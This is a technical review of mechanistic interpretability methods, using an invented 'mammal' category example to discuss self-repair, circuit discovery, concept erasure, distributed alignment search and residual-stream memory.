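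Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to the change in the normalisation scale after ablating a head. They attributed another part to a few late neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the parts separately. Their prompts were like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They zeroed the heads that copy the correct name to the end of the prompt and split the result exactly:

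$$H=D-R-B-N$$

$H$ is the fall in the logit difference between the two names, and $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. $R$ is the part of the difference recovered because certain heads suppress the correct name less after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Of the 0.97 logits recovered after ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL, 0.51 came from $B$, 0.32 from $R$ and the rest from $N$.

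The invented example fits the same equation, with units along the "mammal" direction in place of logits. $D$ is 1.6, and $R$ is 0.3, the amount recovered because MLP9 erases less. $B$ is −1.0, the net of the losses in MLP2 and MLP3 and the head's gain of 0.5, so it doesn't show the head's repair separately. The example has no normalisation term, so $H$ is 1.6 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 2.3.

Something similar may happen in large models. Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from six sizes of Pythia. The 410M model compensated fully, while the 12B model's output was still 0.38 logits lower. When they removed somewhat more from the 12B model, its other attention heads restored a net of only 0.07 logits. But when they held the most responsive heads at their original outputs, the drop in logits grew from 0.58 to 0.88, so large models evidently have backups, even if the net repair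 is small.

These results come from one task with fixed templates. If they also hold for categories, ablating a component in a small model such as GPT-2 small is especially likely to understate its importance. Holding later components at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, is a good way to check for this.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, and that it isn't a reaction to the ablation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons in steps along the dose scale and measured the contribution of 81 later neurons and similar units. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions were close to straight lines:

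$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was clearly different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A counterweight always pushes against the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so it pushes less when an ablation weakens the signal, which looks like compensation.

On this account, the head in the example might follow $0.9-0.5\lambda$, writing 0.4 units at the normal dose of $\lambda=1$ and 0.9 at $\lambda=0$. A single full ablation can't distinguish this from a backup head that switches on only when the usual signal is missing, since both go from 0.4 to 0.9. A half-strength ablation can, because a counterweight would write 0.65 units at $\lambda=0.5$. In the four models, lines fitted at three doses predicted two held-out doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

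The evidence is good for this task, but it doesn't support the claim of "a single explanation". Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be rarer among other units. On the task with two names, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the law, all as counterweights, and the other three remain unexplained. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that the opposition exists before any ablation. It reports that layers correct earlier layers several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs.

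### A circuit for animacy

All these tests require the researcher to choose a component first, whereas circuit discovery searches the whole network. The animacy study that Punzo and colleagues published in July 2026 shows what circuit discovery can and can't establish. The study uses minimal pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Only the verb differs, but the first should continue with a person and the second with a thing or an event. GPT-5.4 proposed the words, the researchers checked them, and Llama 3.3 70B scored each sentence for plausibility.

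The method treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, the input and the logits, and an edge from $u$ to $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. Qwen 3 4B has about 690,000 edges, so patching them one at a time would take far too long. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_{x_v}L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ for the original sentence, $z'_u$ is its output for the other sentence, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the input of $v$.

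This estimate fails when the loss is flat near the original output but steep further away, since the score is then close to zero even if a full patch would change the answer. The version with integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two outputs:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_v}L\Big(z'_u+\frac{k}{m}(z_u-z'_u)\Big)$$

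Punzo and colleagues then patched the highest-scoring edges from the original run into the run on the other sentence, which is denoising. They measured faithfulness with the average logit for people minus the average logit for inanimate nouns:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{other}}}$$

If the measure is 1 for the original sentence and −1 for the other, a circuit that raises the measure from −1 to 0.7 has a faithfulness of 85%, which was the threshold for accepting a circuit.

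Qwen 3 4B reached it with 1.74% of its edges, while GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed about 7% to 13%. The Qwen circuit is still large. It has 12,017 edges, nine times as many as the GPT-2 small circuit, and they touch 668 of the model's roughly 1,190 nodes, including more than half of its heads and MLP layers.

The circuits' faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than that of circuits of the same size made of randomly chosen edges. Repeating the search with different samples of sentence pairs gave largely the same edges.

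To test necessity, the researchers replaced edges in the intact model (noising). Replacing only the top 20 edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. No other group of 20 had nearly as large an effect. In Qwen, the most harmful alternative left faithfulness at 0.58. When they deleted the top 20 edges or the whole circuit and searched again, they found no backup circuit.

MLP0 may largely explain why 20 edges are enough to ruin the answer and why the search finds no backup. It was among the most important components in every model, and the connection from the input to MLP0 scored especially high. If MLP0 receives the wrong verb, every later layer gets misleading information about it. The same edges might be just as necessary for any other task that depends on the verb.

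MLP0 also wrote little along the direction that separates people from inanimate nouns in the output, and later MLP layers made most of the direct contribution. The two kinds of verb were already separate in the embeddings, before MLP0. Punzo and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary interpretation, that MLP0 prepares or passes on information for later layers.

They also tested the circuits on related tasks. One used new sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by some", another replaced the possible answers with names of people, places and products, and a third did both. This table shows each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets. For the names, the researchers kept only the items that the full model got right.

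| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The transfer is uneven, and worst for the circuit that looked sparsest. The good results on new sentences also call for some caution, because the correct answer there is always a person and a circuit that simply favours people would score well. Such a preference could explain why the GPT-2 circuit beats the full model. Punzo and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found a circuit for animacy in this task, and that no single circuit covers animacy in general.

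The study provides limited evidence about "mammal". All of its animate answers are words for people, such as "captain" and "farmer", so it doesn't test whether the model treats dogs as animate. It also measures which kind of noun the model predicts next, whereas the question about "dog" concerns a noun already in the input. To apply the method to that question, one could use "dog" and "trout" as the minimal pair and measure the projection onto the category direction at the noun.

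### Necessary and decodable, but not transferable

Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that a head doesn't necessarily represent "mammal" even if a probe can read "mammal" from its output, ablating it damages the answer, and restoring its original output repairs the damage. The head might only maintain the prompt's general context, for example. If it does carry the category information, moving its output into another prompt should change the answer accordingly.

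Quirke tested this on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen 2.5 7B added or subtracted clock times, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Moving that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control that didn't change the operation raised it by 1.34, so the effect wasn't specific to addition.

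None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed. For "mammal", the test would move a head's output from "A dog is a kind of" into "A trout is a kind of", and Quirke's controls would look like this:

- Same category: move the output from "A salmon is a kind of" instead. If "mammal" rises as much, the patch only disturbs the prompt.
- Same answer: take the output from a prompt that ends in "mammal" without classifying an animal, such as one that asks the model to repeat the word. If this works equally well, the head may carry the output word and not the category of the noun.
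- Same prompt: put the head's own output back. Nothing should change.
- Matched random: add a random change of the same size.

The answer itself has to change, since small shifts in probability are common and prove little.

Passing the transfer test is strong evidence for a head's role, but a head that fails may still carry the category. The target prompt contains the explicit word "trout", and other components may override a single head. In Quirke's positive controls, a vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt clearly asked for something else. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no MLP layers.

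### How consistent and specific circuits are

A component that matters for "mammal" may matter just as much for everything else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this across five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that made this top 10% in at least half of the examples.

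Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were stable from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating the task's own circuit still usually did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, which is the common control. A circuit can therefore pass this control without being specific to its task. Punzo and colleagues compared their animacy circuits with random edges, but not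 with the circuit for an unrelated task.

The circuits overlap so much mainly because they contain the same MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP layers. The low specificity could also be partly a floor effect, because accuracy can't fall much further once an ablation has broken the model.

Single neurons gave the opposite result, and so did sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Low consistency wouldn't be surprising for "mammal", because different neurons may recognise "dog" and "whale" and still write along a shared category direction. One should therefore check what the neurons write before concluding that the model treats each animal separately.

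The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani repeated the search with a second method, relevance patching. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that edge attribution patching found for different tasks. A circuit found with only one scoring method is therefore weak evidence about how the model performs the task.

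### Minimum controls

Someone who claims that certain components matter for "mammal" should at least compare them with an equal number of random components of the same type. For a single MLP layer, this means ablating each of the other MLP layers in turn. A second control is to measure the effect on another category in the same way, such as "tool" at the word "hammer". A third is general language loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct next token in ordinary text, which shows whether the ablation has damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

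The following invented results show how these controls can change the verdict:

| Ablated component | Loss of "mammal" | Loss of "tool" | Rise in general language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 64% | 70% | 4.0 |
| MLP3 | 22% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Average of the other MLP layers | 3% | 3% | 0.02 |

Ablating MLP0 has by far the largest effect on "mammal", but it damages "tool" even more and makes the model useless on ordinary text, so we learn little about mammals in particular from it. MLP0 does write the category, but testing that part of its output requires intervening on the category direction alone. Ablating MLP3 has a third of the effect on "mammal", but nearly all of that effect is specific to "mammal".

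The fourth control is to test on new words. Among hundreds of heads, some will seem important for a particular list of animals by chance. If the researcher picked MLP3 because of its effect on dogs, horses and cows, they should measure the 22% figure on whales, bats and other families not used to choose the component or estimate the direction.

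## Testing the direction itself by removing or swapping it

As the previous section showed, ablating MLP0 removes other information about the word "dog" along with its category, so a wrong answer afterwards doesn't show that the category mattered. Ablating a component that matters only for mammals has the same problem. If MLP3 writes "furry" as well as "mammal", ablating it will worsen answers about mammals but not about tools, even if later layers use only "furry". To find out whether the category matters, a researcher has to change only the part of the vector that represents it.

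### Removing one direction

For a unit-length direction $v$, removal subtracts the vector's projection onto it:

$$x'=x-(v\cdot x)\,v$$

The section on finding a direction used invented two-dimensional vectors for eight animals, with (1, 0) as the "mammal" direction. "Dog" was (5, 3) and "sparrow" was (3, 3). Removing the direction turns both into (0, 3). Real vectors never match this neatly, but here each of the other mammals also becomes identical to one of the non-mammals, so nothing could recover the category from these vectors.

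A projection of 0 may be unusual for a noun, so a gentler test is to set every projection to the average, which is 2 here. Both words then become (2, 3). Researchers can also apply the same formula to one component's output, to test only what that component adds to the residual stream.

A direction that classifies well can still be the wrong one to remove. The covariance-corrected direction, about (0.75, −0.66) at unit length, classified all eight animals correctly, but removing it leaves the averages of the two groups 1.3 apart, and a new cutoff still classifies six of the eight correctly. This happens because the model adds (2, 0) for mammals, and the corrected direction points only partly along that vector.

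### Removing everything a linear probe can use

*Null It Out* (2020) proposes iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal until a linear classifier can do no better than guessing. Each round trains a new classifier on what remains and removes the direction of its weights. The method is named after the nullspace, the set of vectors that a classifier's weights map to zero.

Each round of INLP deletes a dimension. In the two-dimensional example, the second round moves every word to the same point, which erases all distinctions between words, including "mammal". The damage is less extreme in a real model, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that the vectors shrink with every round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one removal based on the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds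 did, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one removal can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. The "if" part holds because, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, replacing each vector with its group's average cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input for every word, so it can only make a constant guess.

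Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot d}\,d$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $d$ the difference of means and $w$ the covariance-corrected weights. LEACE therefore uses the corrected direction to decide how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the example, "dog" and "sparrow" both become (3.76, 3). The average squared change over the eight animals is 1.5, compared with 3.1 when every projection is set to the average.

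A non-linear classifier may still detect the category after LEACE. Suppose that half of the mammals then lie at −1 along some direction, the other half at +1, and all other animals at 0. The two groups have equal averages, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. But two neurons, one active for large positive values and one for large negative values, can separate the groups perfectly, and an MLP layer has thousands of neurons. Even a linear cutoff at 0.5 would classify 75% of the words correctly if the groups were equally large. This is possible because LEACE's guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy.

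INLP has the same weakness, since it also relies on linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* uses neural-network classifiers instead, but *LEACE* reports that earlier non-linear removal methods designed to defeat one type of classifier often failed against other types.

Removing the overall difference between mammals and non-mammals can also leave differences within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes hiding an attribute overall from hiding it within each group that a task separates. For example, the averages for mammals and non-mammals could match even if whales differ from fish in one direction and horses differ from lizards in the opposite direction. A component that handles questions about sea animals could then use the difference between whales and fish. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the removal, so the researcher should check it on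 families that were not included.

### When the probe fails but the answers don't change

If a probe performs at chance after the removal, the removal worked against that type of probe. To find out whether the model needed the information, researchers have to measure its behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and measured how its predictions changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered for the task.

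The removal method affects this kind of result. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment, intervening on one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a claim about which layer matters could just reflect the damage the method does.

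Removing "mammal" at a single layer has a further problem. The vector still identifies the word as "dog", so the next MLP layer may look the category up again. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which removes the concept from the input to every layer, fitting each removal on vectors that the previous removals have already changed. The following results are for part of speech, in bits needed per byte of text (lower is better):

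| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. They probably do, but that alone can't explain how poor the Pythia figures are. A predictor that uses only how common each token is, with no information about the part of speech of the surrounding words, would do better than the scrubbed models. The removal must also have put later layers into states they handle badly. Removing a few random directions is a weak control for this, because those directions capture little of the variation between words. For "mammal", removing the direction of an unrelated category such as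 "tool" would be a fairer comparison. *LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

If removing the direction at "dog" reduces a probe for "mammal" to chance but the model still completes "A dog is a kind of" correctly, the model may not use the category at "dog". But attention heads may have copied the category to later positions before the removal, a later layer may have recomputed it, or an MLP layer may read it non-linearly. If the answer changes, the direction may also have carried some information about "furry", and losing that may have caused the change.

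### Swapping "mammal" for "bird"

Removal leaves a dog that belongs to no class of animal, which the model has probably never had to represent. Swapping avoids this by replacing the mammal part of "dog" with the bird part of "sparrow". If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the category subspace, the new vector is

$$x'_{\text{dog}}=x_{\text{dog}}+VV^{\top}\big(x_{\text{sparrow}}-x_{\text{dog}}\big)$$

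The swapped subspace usually needs more than one direction. Suppose the four coordinates of a vector represent "animal", "mammal", "bird" and the particular species, with "dog" at (2, 1, 0, 7) and "sparrow" at (2, 0, 1, 3). Replacing only the second coordinate of "dog" with that of "sparrow" gives (2, 0, 0, 7), which represents neither a mammal nor a bird. Replacing both the second and third gives (2, 0, 1, 7), which represents a bird but keeps the species coordinate of "dog".

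The swap should change some answers and leave others alone:

| Prompt | Before | After a swap of the category only |
|---|---|---|
| "The body of the dog is covered in" | fur | feathers |
| "To have young, the dog" | gives birth | lays eggs |
| "Next to a teacup, the dog looks" | big | big |
| "Many families keep the dog as a" | pet | pet |

A sparrow is a good source for the swap because it is small and rarely a pet. If the answer changes from "big" to "small", the swap has transferred other features of the sparrow along with its category. Taking the bird part from "penguin" instead of "sparrow" should have the same effect, and taking the mammal part from "horse" should change nothing. Sakata and colleagues computed their causality scores from a similar edit, but they checked only category names.

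A result where "fur" doesn't change is harder to interpret. The subspace may be wrong, or later heads may retrieve "fur" directly from the word "dog" without using its category. Questions about made-up properties, such as being "daxable", avoid the second problem because the model hasn't learned to associate those properties with dogs.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from the effects of swapping. The researcher first writes down a causal model, a small diagram of the steps that the network supposedly follows. One step might be "decide whether the noun is a mammal or a bird". DAS then looks for a subspace that behaves like the result of that step:

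1. Pick a base input ("dog") and a source input ("sparrow").
2. Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the causal model's answer after the same swap.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the two agree, and repeat with other pairs.

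The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the network's answer matches the causal model's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a variant called Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of coordinates $k$.

DAS can find a subspace that works without representing the intended concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, tested it on lexical entailment, the relation by which "dog" implies "mammal". The learned subspace matched the causal model perfectly, but it could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words. A "mammal" subspace could likewise be a collection of parts for "dog", "horse" and "whale", which is a good reason to test it on families that were not used to train it.

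### Property inheritance

Of the studies that use DAS, the one by Rodriguez and colleagues (NAACL 2025) comes closest to the question of categories. In their causal model, the answer to "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" is yes if the first noun has the property and the second noun is a kind of the first. They looked for the subspace that carries whether the second noun is a kind of the first. Replacing its contents with those from a question about birds and orchids should turn "yes" into "no".

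Rodriguez and colleagues took nouns from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects, and built 4,032 pairs for each measure of similarity. Half of the pairs matched a category with a true member. They trained Boundless DAS on 3,000 pairs and tested it on the rest, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, they trained DAS to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The control scores were always lower, so the method can't fit every mapping equally well.

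The section on choosing words covered part of this study, including the fall from 85% to 67% in Gemma 2 9B. In the full results, the size of the fall on the reversed test (dissimilar members, similar non-members) depends on the measure of similarity. These are the best scores after training on balanced data.

| Model | Similarity from text: balanced | Reversed | Similarity from people's judgements: balanced | Reversed |
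|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 81% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 85% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 67% |

The conclusion that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" is well supported for similarity as people judge it, where scores fall by 17 or 18 points. For similarity derived from the contexts in which words appear, they fall by only 3 to 5 points.

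The models' own mistakes on these items may still explain some of the larger drop. On balanced data, the swaps succeed about as often as the models answer correctly. Scoring each swap against the model's own answer to the source question would show how much these mistakes contribute.

The subspace they found carries a yes-or-no relation between two nouns and should work equally well for chairs and furniture, so it isn't specific to "mammal" either. But the lesson still applies to "mammal". A subspace that passes on dogs and sparrows but fails on dolphins and lizards represents something like "typical mammal", and its label should reflect that. Such a subspace may still be useful, for instance for predicting which animals the model will misclassify.

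One can also check whether two labels refer to different subspaces. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained DAS subspaces for several explanations of how a model picks a pronoun for, say, a technician. For example, the model might reuse the pronoun stated earlier or follow the stereotype for the occupation. Intervening on any of these subspaces could change the model's answer. They then froze the subspaces and tested each on the data for the others. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the subspace for the stated pronoun scored 0.94 on the data meant to isolate stereotypes, higher than the stereotype subspace itself (0.81). A study of "mammal" could train a second subspace for "furry" and run the same cross-test.

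### How a swap can work through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the answer as intended even if the model doesn't use that subspace for the task. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

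The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third passes the number from the input to the output.

Now swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and the dormant unit, from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) for the source and (1, 0, 1) for the base.
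2. Their projections onto the direction differ by $4/\sqrt2$, entirely because of the disconnected unit.
3. The swap adds this difference times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0).
4. The base vector becomes (3, 2, 1), so the dormant unit is now active.
5. The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the swap had changed the right unit, although the third unit is still 1. The disconnected unit differed between the inputs, and the dormant unit affected the output.

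MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used the previous section's task about Mary and John and looked for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but they still found a direction in its neurons with DAS that seemed to matter.

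| Swapped part | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

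A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears along with a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and swapping all the neurons slightly helps the model. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that the three most relevant heads can't read.)

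They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. If MLP0 writes "mammal" and a head in layer 9 reads it, DAS could find a "mammal" direction in the neurons of MLP5 even if MLP5 plays no part. They also showed that editing a fact in an MLP layer is nearly equivalent to an intervention of this kind, which would explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work in layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact.

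### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the correct answer, yet part of its direction has no effect on the output. When they removed that part and repeated the swap from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so 80% of the effect was gone.

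That figure depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. A swap along a direction requires a unit vector, and at unit length the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction among the hidden units affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the two directions. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

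Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The other measure, the drop in the model's preference for the correct name, can be large even when no answer changes. If the model's probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has dropped by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such contributions together would change the answer. Both points are reasonable, and a study can easily report both numbers.

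In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so finding one is unsurprising. DAS needs many training pairs and testing on new pairs.

The two groups largely agree on the names task. Wu and colleagues also found that the layer-8 MLP carries almost no information about the position of the names. They applied DAS at several points within that layer, and the score rose from about 11% at the layer's input to 48% at the attention output and 69% at the layer's output. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, so the heads seem to carry the information jointly. DAS scores at the same points for "mammal" at "dog" would usefully complement the projections onto the category direction.

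### Checks for a "mammal" subspace

Makelov and colleagues recommend learning subspaces in the residual stream, because everything that earlier components add at a position must pass through it. If a researcher tests a subspace of an MLP layer's neurons instead, swapping all the neurons should have an effect in the same direction as swapping the subspace. Removing the disconnected part of the subspace and scaling the rest back to unit length should not destroy the effect. Failing either check is a warning but not proof, because two real contributions within a layer might cancel.

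It also helps to find the direction without relying on the effect of swapping. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. For "mammal", the difference of means is the obvious comparison. If its cosine with the learned direction is near zero, the researcher should check whether "dog" and "sparrow" differ along the part of the learned direction that later components read. In the three-unit network, inputs don't differ along that part, because the dormant unit is always 0.

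## Testing whether the category is kept in a memory-like subspace

If a swap at layer 10 turns "fur" into "feathers", components after layer 10 respond to the category. The swap doesn't show how long the category had been there, or whether it would still be in the same place at layer 20. Researchers often describe the residual stream as the network's memory. A subspace would be memory-like for "mammal" if components write the category into it at the token "dog", the category stays there in a stable form across layers, and later components read it from there.

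### Four predictions

The idea leads to four predictions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

| Prediction | Measurement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe works across layers | Train a probe at layer 5 and test the same weights at later layers, on unseen families | It fails where newly trained probes still work |
| Several components add to the same direction | Project each component's output onto a direction estimated beforehand | One component writes nearly everything, or the writes mostly cancel |
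| Other writes interfere little | Track how widely the projections spread within each group of animals | The spread grows as fast as it does along random directions |
| Later components read it | Replace only the category part of a later component's input | The output changes no more than after a random change of the same size |

The researcher should keep the fixed probe's weights but refit its cutoff at each layer, because later components may shift the projections of all nouns together. Suppose new probes trained at layer 20 reach 92% accuracy. If the layer-5 probe still reaches 88% there, the category is still encoded along the same direction. If it reaches only 55%, later components have moved the category to another direction, cancelled it along the old one, or added too much noise there.

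Interference along the "mammal" direction should be compared with interference along random directions, because a single write has little effect on most directions. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a write of length 50 in a random direction has a typical projection of $50/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.8, onto the "mammal" direction. Low interference from a single write therefore doesn't show that the model protects the direction. Thirty such independent writes would typically add up to about 4.3, which is more than the 3.6 units that separated "dog" from "sparrow" in the invented accounts.

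### Why a growing projection proves little

The difference between mammals and other animals along a fixed direction can grow across layers because the whole vector is growing, even though it looks as if the category is accumulating in a memory. Suppose the difference grows from 3 units at layer 5 to 12 units at layer 25, while the vector's length grows from 40 to 160. The difference is then 7.5% of the length at both layers. Layer normalisation divides by the scale of the vector, so a component at layer 25 receives no stronger a "mammal" signal than one at layer 5. The typical projection onto a random direction would also have quadrupled.

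The signal that later components receive can shrink even when the stream keeps the whole difference. If the difference stays at 3 units while the vector's length quadruples to 160, the signal falls to a quarter of its earlier strength. An MLP layer that amplifies "mammal" may only be compensating for this. Researchers should therefore report the difference relative to the vector's length or to the spread within the groups.

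Accumulation has a similar problem. The stream is a sum, so it trivially accumulates "mammal", as it does every random direction. A stronger claim is that the components' writes agree in sign more than chance would predict. The size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual writes measures this agreement. In the invented accounts for "dog" and "sparrow", the ratio is 3.6/4.8 = 0.75. For six equally large writes, it would average about 0.31 if their signs were random and would be 1 if their signs were all the same. The "mammal" direction again has to come from other families of animals.

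### Components that clear the stream

The idea of the residual stream as memory goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who called its dimensions "memory" or "bandwidth". They noted that a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions, and speculated that some components free up room by clearing what earlier ones wrote. If they are right, the "mammal" representation might stay in the stream only until a later component clears it.

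Janiak and colleagues found an example in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a component's output $b$ through the layers, they used the projection ratio

$$PR(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means that all of the output is still present, and 0 means that none of it is. For one head in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the output.

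To check that these heads respond to the earlier write, Janiak and colleagues removed it from the vectors that supply the heads' values. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91.

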